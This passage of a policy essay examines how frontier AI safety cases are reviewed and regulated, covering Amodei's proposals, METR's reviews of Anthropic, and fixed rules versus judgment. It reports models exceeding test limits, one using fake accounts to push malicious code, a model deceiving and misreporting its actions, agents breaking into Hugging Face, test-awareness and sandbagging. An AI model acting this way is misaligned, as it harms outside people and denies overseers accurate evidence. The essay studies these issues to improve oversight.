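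4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement.
5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The first element would close the gap the lawyers see in the EU Act, because the duty would start at training instead of release. The second would take the final decision away from the company. Together they would change who judges a safety case, and when, far more than how specific the requirement is. "Unacceptable" is as broad as anything in Article 55, so a lot would depend on the evaluators' skill. Amodei does want a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions.

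The speed limit comes closest to a prescriptive rule. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that one option is to make companies wait 60 to 90 days after they finish training a model before using it to help develop the next one. Anthropic already waits 14 days.

An inspector could check the date in the company's computer logs, but somebody would have to decide which models have "significantly greater capabilities", because the wait would apply only to those. A company could train a series of slightly better models and argue that none was a significant step. The factory that split one hazard into two to stay under its risk threshold used the same trick. A regulator could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed a wait.

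OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day, November 30. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman ask for shared standards and for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new threshold. Downes (2026) dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits." Downes also notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as a way to track progress. A regulator could write a perplexity figure into a rule, but perplexity does not directly show what harm a model could do.

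### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that big companies want rules that they can afford and their smaller rivals cannot, not that assessors would go easy on the companies they assess. He wrote that audits and embedded evaluators are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

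A fixed compliance cost does weigh more heavily on smaller companies. A cost of $20 million a year would be 0.04% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, 4% for one that earns $500 million and 40% for one that earns $50 million. But a law can exempt small companies, as California's and New York's largely do, and Amodei's proposals are for frontier developers. A company just above the revenue threshold would still carry a heavier burden, relative to its revenue, than the largest companies. Sacks's objection would be much stronger if the law also treated each customized version of a frontier model as a new model.

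Exempting small developers leaves their models uncovered. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially ones that anyone can download and modify. Covering those models would mean regulating the businesses that Sacks wants to protect.

The waiting period also fits the charge badly. A wait would most hurt the company whose new model would have sped up its own research the most, which is probably a leading company such as Anthropic. Rivals further behind would lose less, particularly if "significantly greater" meant greater than the best models already in use. However, Anthropic has not adopted the 60- to 90-day wait on its own, and a law that binds everyone would put it at less of a disadvantage than acting alone. Its support for such a law is therefore consistent with both public spirit and self-interest, and is little evidence of whether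 the law would be a good one.

In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to reject regulation but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. A legislature can reduce the danger of relying on the companies by having its own experts write the tests and define "frontier model", since those details decide who bears the cost.

Amodei's plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026). The heads of other AI companies were friendlier to regulation in general. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that "there is no path forward without regulation", but that doesn't amount to endorsing Amodei's five elements. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public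 affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that overriding a veto would take Republican votes.

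## Outside review of AI safety cases: findings, gaming and capture

Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside every frontier AI company. Anthropic has already let outsiders examine several of its safety arguments. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done so most often. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

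### The right answer for the wrong reasons

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The section works like a safety case, with eight claims supporting the conclusion that the risk is low.

| Claim | Anthropic's verdict |
|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2. Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
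| 3. Models have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about | Very unlikely |
| 4. Expected harm from unknown misalignment that appears only in some situations | Low |
| 5. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claims 2 and 4 | Likely |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from the misalignment in claim 3 | Somewhat likely |
| 7. Anthropic has considered the ways harm could happen | Sufficiently |
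| 8. Risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned | Low |

Claim 6 is fairly weak, so the argument depends heavily on claims 1 and 3. To support claim 3, Anthropic cited its experience with earlier models, its work on training processes designed to cause trouble, how it trained the current models, and its own tests of their behavior.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July 2026 had indeed been low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

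An invented example shows why the reason matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is secretly misaligned, a 2% chance that such a model could carry out a catastrophic plan, and a 30% chance that Anthropic would then fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.06%. If the next model has a 50% chance of being able to carry out the plan and nothing else changes, the risk rises 25-fold, to 1.5%. A developer whose safety argument relies on its models' limits has to make that argument again for each more capable model, and at some point the argument will stop being true.

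METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described its review as "relatively lightweight". Even so, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic uses automated systems to look through records of what the models have done, and blocks some actions in advance.

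Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. According to Jurkovic and colleagues, it made no redactions, and its comments led to small changes but did not alter their conclusions.

### What other outside reviews found

METR had reviewed Anthropic's arguments three times before, starting with a practice report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). METR published a fifth review in November 2026.

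| Review | Anthropic's argument | What METR used | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Unredacted drafts, other private material, staff interviews | Agreed that the risk was low, with a stated disagreement |
| March 2026 | Low risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Five passages withheld from the public, answers to more than two dozen questions | Objected mainly that the model may have recognized the tests |
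| May 2026 | Very low risk from models automating research | Private material | Agreed, but found the evidence inadequate |
| October 2026 | Low risk from misalignment | The internal report only | Agreed, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited |
| November 2026 | Low risk from models automating AI research | The private report and extensive other data | Agreed, but thought the models might have crossed a warning threshold |

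The May review was the harshest. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude. METR (2026) objected that the survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed only because its own tests supported the conclusion, as did the lack of any public sign that the model was automating a key field.

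METR published two versions of that review. One assessed the report as METR first received it, and the other allowed for the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Publishing only the later version would have hidden some of the mistakes the review found.

Government testers have found problems by running the models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, which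 it no longer does by default. The test revealed dangerous behavior that a safety case would need to explain, but it also exposed outsiders to that behavior.

Outside review can uncover problems even before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during security tests, and found three. While assembling transcripts for METR to review, Anthropic's staff noticed a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

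### When OpenAI's own judgment stopped a release

In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch the next month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* that it had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back. It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one testing whether it stayed within the scope people had authorized and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*.

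This is good evidence that a company with broad discretion sometimes uses it against its own commercial interest. No outside reviewer is known to have forced the decision, and no law required the model to reach a particular score. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so it still had a new model to sell. A company might find the same decision much harder if its product were a year old and a rival had just overtaken it.

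Outsiders also can't calculate how often OpenAI's judgment is right. They know about one model that failed, but to judge the passing standard they would need the scores of the models that passed, including any that barely passed. Canceling a release does not by itself stop a company from using the model internally.

### Narrow claims and convenient tests

A developer can make its case easier by narrowing the claim. In the report that METR reviewed in May, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR replied that AI could speed up AI research a great deal before automating it fully, and that this could also be dangerous. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that by October, most of the METR staff who examined the question thought Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice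 as fast as before, and attributed most of the increase to AI. Anthropic may have overlooked the point in February, but either way its claim was easier to defend.

Assessing each model only when it is released also narrows the safety claim, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR instead assessed the risk from all the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were each using internally over one month. In a later progress report, METR (2026) called such periodic company-wide reviews much more promising than the usual review of one model on its release.

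The choice of tests gives a developer even more room to game a safety case. METR's main estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, but other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. A company that tried them all and published the lowest estimate could defend every step of its calculation. There is no documented case of a frontier developer doing this deliberately. The survey with the miscounted answer shows that the choice of evidence can favor the developer, but the cause may have been carelessness. A reviewer can guard against this by asking the developer to choose its tests and assumptions before it sees the results, and to report all of them.

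### Moving a threshold as a model approaches it

The August report also revised two of Anthropic's thresholds, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. Three months later, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic therefore revised its automated research threshold at about the time its models came close to the early warning threshold.

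A developer learns most about where a threshold should be when a model gets near it, so the timing alone does not show that Anthropic moved the threshold to avoid crossing it. METR also agreed that the risk was still low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange in which a critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

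Outsiders could more easily tell learning from gaming if developers assessed each model against both the old threshold and the new one. If a model crossed the old threshold but not the new one, the developer would have to explain publicly what it had learned since setting the old one.

### Too little access, too late

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let three outside researchers investigate, and METR published their findings. The researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises with about 1,300 transcripts, according to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026). If they had split the transcripts and each read for eight hours a day, they would have had less than seven minutes per transcript. They still found a plausible motive: the agents were trying to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted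 its security staff more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running them during these tests.

Anthropic gave METR more time for the November assessment, from August 12 to October 29. METR saw test scores for unreleased models and internal training data, and interviewed researchers. Anthropic could still decline any request. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so its account of them depends on Anthropic's measurements.

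A review can also arrive too late to affect a decision. METR published its verdict on the July 15 models 113 days later, on November 5. By November 12, outsiders were discussing the test results of a later model, Mythos 5.2. A late review can improve the next safety case, but it cannot stop the company from using the model under review.

### Publishing the verdict without the evidence

In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate, but it left out the most worrying part of the company's own assessment.

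In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that it also could not show most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

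The reason is serious, because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the danger the review is meant to assess. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and readers cannot tell which purpose each one serves. METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It used that right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers still had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". A second group of experts, without ties to either organization, could read the full version and say publicly whether they agree.

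A veto is worse than a redaction, because nobody outside would know the review existed. If a company commissioned five reviews and vetoed the two most critical, the public would see only the three more favorable ones. There is no known case of this, and Anthropic let METR publish some severe criticism that it could have blocked.

### When the model recognizes the test

An AI model can learn to recognize a test, and could then behave differently during it, even if nobody at the company intended this. A wall can't detect that it is on a test rig, and a loan doesn't perform better because a bank examiner is reviewing it. Car makers have cheated by deliberately writing software that detects a test, as when Volkswagen programmed diesel engines to pollute less in the laboratory.

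Suppose a model breaks rules in none of the runs it recognizes as tests and in 10% of all other runs. If it recognizes 40 of every 100 tests, the testers will see six violations. If a new version recognizes 80, they will see two. The new version will look much safer, but it breaks rules as often as before in real use.

AISI and Anthropic face this problem with the model that wrote malicious code. Newer Claude models behaved better when the testers repeated the scenario, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether they improved because of better training or because they detected the test. METR (2026) had warned in its March review that test awareness might weaken Anthropic's assessment, and Anthropic's August report lists this possibility among its limitations.

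Anthropic measures how often its models recognize tests. Investigators look inside the model for signs that it regards a situation as a test, and a judge scores how far this affects its behavior from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness shaped a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behavior.

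A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better or worse than usual. It may behave better if it thinks someone is testing its honesty, but attack more freely if it thinks it is playing a hacking game. In the four break-ins that Anthropic found, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. To measure the effect, a developer could suppress the internal signs of test awareness and see whether the model's behavior changes, or compare its behavior in tests with its behavior in ordinary use.

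A model may also put less effort into some tasks without saying so. AI researchers call this sandbagging when it is deliberate. In its August report, Anthropic considers sandbagging spread over many tasks and argues that its safeguards would probably keep it from causing a catastrophe.

Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, could undermine a safety case in two ways. Developers increasingly use their models to help with safety research, so a model that quietly does poor work could weaken the evidence even if everyone at the company is honest. A model that holds back during a capability test would also look less dangerous than it is. METR agreed with Anthropic in October mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and sandbagging would undermine that kind of evidence.

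### Whom the reviewers depend on

METR does not accept cash from AI companies for its reviews, but it accepts free use of their models for its research. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this access is worth millions of dollars and that METR is not really independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those companies' employees.

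SE Gyges traces a less direct financial link through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organization METR split off from and a RAND program that recently gave METR $10 million. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, is married to the company's president, and co-wrote the pilot report that METR reviewed in 2025. SE Gyges says an accounting firm with similar ties would probably have to decline the audit.

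People also move between the companies, the evaluators and government. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote its October review, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the organization that METR came from and became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. Few people outside the companies have the skills for this work, so an evaluator that refused to hire the companies' former staff might not be able to do it. Nobody seems to have tested whether evaluators with such ties are more lenient.

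METR's record is hard to reconcile with simple capture. It told readers that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, published the miscounted survey answer and disclosed the redactions. But in at least four of its five reviews, it agreed that the risk was low. We would expect this if the risk was low, but also if METR was willing to criticize the details but not the conclusion. Giving the same private material to a reviewer without these ties would help to distinguish between these explanations. A central fund could pay that reviewer and assign the work at random, as in the Gujarat pollution experiment.

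Dependence on access may be a bigger problem than money. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands and can withdraw its cooperation. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, along with company computers and a place to work. Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis, according to an article by Akinai Kanehiro (2026) on a Japanese news site. This removes one of the main weaknesses of the October review. But people who work beside a company's staff every day may come to share their outlook, and Anthropic chose the evaluator itself. A law could require companies to give evaluators access and let a regulator choose the evaluators.

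### An AI audit law that few employers visibly followed

New York City requires bias audits of software that ranks or screens job applicants, under Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias at least once a year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants.

The auditor must follow a prescribed calculation, dividing each group's selection rate by the rate for the group selected most often. If the software selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.6. But the law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the software.

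Employers also have a lot of discretion over whether the law applies to them. The law covers software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and an employer can conclude that its managers still make the decision. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%). Outsiders could not tell whether the other employers were breaking the law, because some may not have used such software or may have judged that theirs fell outside the definition.

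The New York State Comptroller's *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the city's enforcement agency checked 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases. The agency relied mainly on complaints and received two in two years, which is unsurprising because rejected applicants may never learn that software ranked the applications.

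## Which parts of an AI safety case a rule can fix

New York City's hiring law prescribed the calculation an auditor must do but let employers decide whether they needed an audit. A rule could likewise settle some parts of a frontier AI safety case but not others, so a regulator has to consider each part separately.

A fixed rule suits a part of a safety case if following the rule really deals with the problem, an outsider can easily check whether the company followed it, and it will still make sense until someone amends it. The table applies these tests to nine parts and gives what defenders of judgment, defenders of fixed rules and supporters of a combination would probably want for each.

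| Part | Judgment | Fixed rules | Combination | Would a fixed rule be accurate, checkable and slow to date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Company describes the uses it thinks relevant | Standard form with an expiry date | Standard form, with reasons for anything left out | Mostly, yes, yes |
| Threat models | Company works out how harm could happen | List of threats to cover | Minimum list, plus a search by a separate team | Partly, yes, no |
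| Capability tests | Company chooses tests and defends them | Named tests and scores | Company chooses; fixed reporting | No, yes, no |
| Safeguard tests | Company decides how hard to attack its own safeguards | Set number of attacks and failures allowed | Minimum test, plus attacks chosen by outsiders | Partly, yes, partly |
| Security | Protection in proportion to the threat | List of controls | Short list, plus attempted break-ins | Partly, mostly, partly |
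| Monitoring after release | Company decides what to watch | Set records and response times | Set records; company chooses detection methods | Partly, yes, partly |
| Incident reports | Company reports what it considers serious | Listed events and deadlines | Listed events, plus anything as serious | Mostly, yes, yes |
| Reviewer access | Company and reviewer negotiate | Minimum time, records and right to publish | Same minimum, with more on request | Yes, yes, mostly |
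| Final verdict | Assessor decides whether the argument convinces | Approval if every score passes | Assessor decides, but a failed minimum blocks approval | No, yes, no |

### Scope and threats

An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case found some gaps that a form could have caught and one that it could not. The company had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) objected that the safety case did not define "severe harm", so they had to supply their own definition, such as a single incident that costs more than $1 billion. The safety case also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

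A rule could require every company to state the model version, the tools it can use, who can use it, what harms the safety case covers and when the case expires. An official could check these entries in minutes, and the list would change little as models improve. The expiry date matters because Google DeepMind's argument depends on the model lacking certain abilities, and the company is trying to improve some of them, as the reviewers pointed out. But a company could state all of this and still choose too narrow a scope, so an assessor would have to judge what it left out.

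The reviewers also challenged the claim in Google DeepMind's threat model that an AI model would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had hidden anything and the update came through a trusted channel.

A government could add that threat to a required list now, and a separate team told to look for others may find some the list omits.

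### Capability tests

Fixed pass marks are poorly suited to tests of what a model can do, because models improve quickly. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of software tasks AI agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Suppose a regulator writes a test whose hardest task is eight times as long as current models can manage. At that pace, models will be able to complete the task after 21 months, and the test will no longer distinguish a capable model from a much more capable one. If progress is now twice as fast, as METR staff estimated for Anthropic's models, the test will become outdated in less than a year. By comparison, new regulations under Britain's Factories Act took five years on average.

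A rule about how companies report their tests would last longer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts to draw up *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. A company following it reports the exact model version, the number of test questions, the safeguards that were active, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, and how uncertain the results are. The company also states what result would have changed its conclusion and whether it decided that in advance. If some details are too dangerous to publish, an independent body can read them and issue a statement.

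The checklist covers how well a test is reported, not how good the test is, so a company could answer every question about a test that was far too easy. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found this kind of gap in the Google DeepMind case. They thought the results moderately supported the claim that the model lacked top human-level stealth on the test tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

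### Zero failures in 3,000 trials

Safeguard tests look more promising for a numerical rule. Suppose a rule requires a company to send its model 3,000 independent harmful requests and blocks the release if the safeguards fail even once. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 0.1%. A company that passes can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number of trials *n* with no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*.

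But this limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose 5% of real harmful requests are of a kind that nobody tested, perhaps requests in a rare language, and the safeguards fail on 10% of those. The true failure rate is then at least 5% × 10% = 0.5%, five times the 0.1% limit.

More trials of the same kind would not help. With 30,000 trials, the limit would fall to 0.01%, but the true rate would still be 0.5% or more. Testing 30 requests of the missing kind would have a 96% chance of revealing the problem.

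The trials also have to be independent. If a company writes 30 requests and rewords each one 100 times, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the company has effectively run only 30 trials, and the limit is about 10%. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) notes that a model's outputs are not always independent, and that attackers change their prompts in response to what the model does. Even at a failure rate of 0.1%, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

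A company could also repeat the test until it passed. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of passing on any one attempt, but about a 51% chance of passing at least once in 14. So the rule would have to require companies to report every attempt.

The choice of attacks greatly affects how often safeguards fail in a test. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested four leading models with both randomly assembled and expert-guided attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that 63 of 1,000 random attacks reliably defeated the weakest model's safeguards in at least one area, compared with 385 of 500 expert-guided ones. For the next weakest model, the figures were 18 and 231. The random attacks still exposed mostly the same weak points, so a standard test can be useful for comparing companies even if it badly understates how often their safeguards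 fail.

FAR.AI has turned its tests into a minimum standard. Timm and colleagues warn that meeting it does not guarantee that a model is secure, but argue that a company whose model falls short has neglected defenses that others already use. The test can serve as a minimum even though it already cannot rank the strongest safeguards, since the other two models did not fail under either kind of attack.

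### What judgment would permit without the number

Without the 3,000-trial rule, a company could run 200 trials, see no failures and call its safeguards robust, though that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1.5%. A rival might use the same word after 20,000 trials, and a reader who saw only the summaries could not tell which company had tested more. The first company could also leave out the kinds of request that its engineers expected to make the safeguards fail, without writing anything false.

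A careful company could use the same freedom to test much better than the rule requires. With 300 trials, it could test ten unusual kinds of request 30 times each, and would probably find the fault that 3,000 ordinary trials had missed.

A template can make it harder to avoid the question of what to test. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) breaks the claim that safeguards keep risk low into smaller claims that a company must defend separately. Three of these are that the test requests represent what real users would ask, that the testers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and that the model behaves in the test as it will in use. In the 3,000-trial example, an assessor could ask for evidence that the test requests were representative and discover that the company had none for the rare language.

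Feakins and colleagues object to turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case should change with the system and its setting. This is a strong objection to a rule that dictates the whole argument, but a weaker one to a rule that requires a company to address certain questions and lets it add its own.

The number can also go out of date. Reichherzer and colleagues tested a model that sometimes wrote insecure code, before and after training meant to prevent this. With 2,000 trials of each version, they typically saw no failures in either, and they needed a few hundred thousand trials in total to show that the training had helped. They then developed a method that makes failures artificially common, measures how often they occur, and calculates the original rate from that. The method could estimate rates down to around one in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labeled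 trials. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

A rule that required 3,000 ordinary trials would give companies no credit for using this method. A rule that set a maximum failure rate would let them use it, but an assessor would have to decide whether to trust the extrapolation. A regulator could keep the 3,000 trials as a minimum, accept other methods as extra evidence, and have outside experts choose further requests without showing them to the company in advance.

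### Security, monitoring and incidents

A security rule could limit how many people can copy a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Inspectors can check such limits, but a company that meets every one may still have a weakness that a skilled thief would find, so it is also useful to have testers attempt break-ins. Some protections, such as secure buildings and special hardware, take years to plan. Regulators should settle those requirements early, even if they have to correct the details later, because a rule issued after a company has built its data center may be too late.

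Monitoring after release is harder to prescribe because the best ways to detect misuse keep changing. Schuett and colleagues would leave the methods open but suggest that standards bodies could set objectives, such as a level of resistance to attack. Clymer and colleagues propose that the company keep attacking its own safeguards after release and correct any rising risk within a month, before it passes the agreed limit, though they call the month an arbitrary stand-in. A regulator could fix a deadline and a list of records to keep. The EU Code already requires companies to keep detailed safety records for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

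A rule could also set when a safety case lapses. *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that changes to a system can make an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, and recommends that findings expire automatically when their main assumptions no longer hold. A new tool or a serious incident would be an easy trigger to check, but a gradual change in how people use the model would be much harder to define.

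Deadlines for reporting incidents are the easiest part to fix by rule, and the EU, California and New York have all set them. To reduce disputes over what counts as an incident, a rule could list clear cases, such as a model breaking into another organization's computers, and add a general duty to report anything equally serious.

Companies also learn about flaws from outsiders. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that researchers who find ways around safeguards face inconsistent reporting channels and confidentiality agreements that stop them from going public. Both have a stake, as Barton-Cooper has reported such flaws and Gleave runs FAR.AI. For ordinary software faults, Schuett and colleagues favor following established practice, which protects people who report in good faith and lets them publish after a set time. They are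 more cautious about flaws specific to AI models, because often nobody knows how to fix them and publication could help attackers.

### Access and the final verdict

Rules on reviewers' access could remove problems such as Anthropic's right to veto METR's October review and the six-day limit on the visit to OpenAI. A law could set a minimum time for reviews, list the records and staff that reviewers may consult, and give reviewers the right to publish their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that reviewers need access to the model's internals, the training process, governance records and staff.

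It describes four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. The second, which it recommends for leading companies, requires more private information and looks at the company as a whole. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. A law should therefore treat the access auditors have today as a minimum and let the regulator raise it.

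Defenders of fixed rules might also want a number for the final verdict, such as 95% confidence that the model is safe enough. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a fragment of an argument about cyberattacks, with seven parts that all had to be right. If doubts about the parts are independent, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in each part, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. With 97% confidence in each part, confidence in the fragment is only about 81%.

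Hardly anyone could show that a claim about future hackers deserves 99.3% confidence rather than 97%. A company that needed 95% overall could reach it by raising each figure slightly, and an assessor would struggle to prove any of the changes wrong. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found the numbers hard to produce, but thought that trying could improve a safety case by showing which doubts matter most. They knew of no standard guidelines for measuring confidence in such arguments.

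A rule can still specify who gives the verdict, when it is due, and whether the assessor must publish reasons. It can also block approval if the model fails a minimum test. Like the output floor for banks, such a test would limit the worst judgments but would not make the others accurate.

### The seven assumptions in late 2026

Schuett and colleagues preferred principles because of seven assumptions about conditions in 2024. The first was that the risks are poorly understood. That still holds for misalignment, since METR is not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It holds less well for chemical and biological misuse, where McCaslin and colleagues see more agreement than in other areas about which capabilities are dangerous.

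Safety practices have matured, but companies have better ways to describe their safety work than to measure how safe their models are. Schuett and colleagues gave three examples of company safety policies in 2024. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). There is now also a reporting checklist, a template for safeguards and a minimum standard. But GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models.

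The third assumption was that developers are best placed to invent safety practices. That may still be true of safeguards, but outsiders did much of the recent work on tests, templates and reporting. They still depend on the companies. For example, the method for estimating rare failures needs detailed probabilities from two versions of a model, which an outside tester may not have.

Developers' incentives still differ from the public's. The cost of defeating safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between the models FAR.AI tested, although the better defenses were publicly known. Some companies may simply be less skilled, but the variation is still a good reason to set a minimum standard. OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra shows that developers don't always act on those incentives.

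The fifth assumption, that regulators know too little, still largely holds. Governments have gained expertise since 2024, but mostly in bodies that cannot block a release. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, has found dangerous behavior in a leading model, but it is not a regulator. The EU's AI Office and New York's new office have legal powers, but neither has yet shown how well it can judge a company's safety work.

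The Google DeepMind review partly supports the sixth assumption, that assessing a company's practices is easier than writing detailed rules. It took six people about four person-months to find serious gaps, with little help from the company. But they were not government officials, and they could not tell whether sandbagging had happened, only that Google DeepMind had not ruled it out.

The last assumption, that developers can cope with uncertain rules, still fits the largest companies, but less well as smaller companies approach the frontier.

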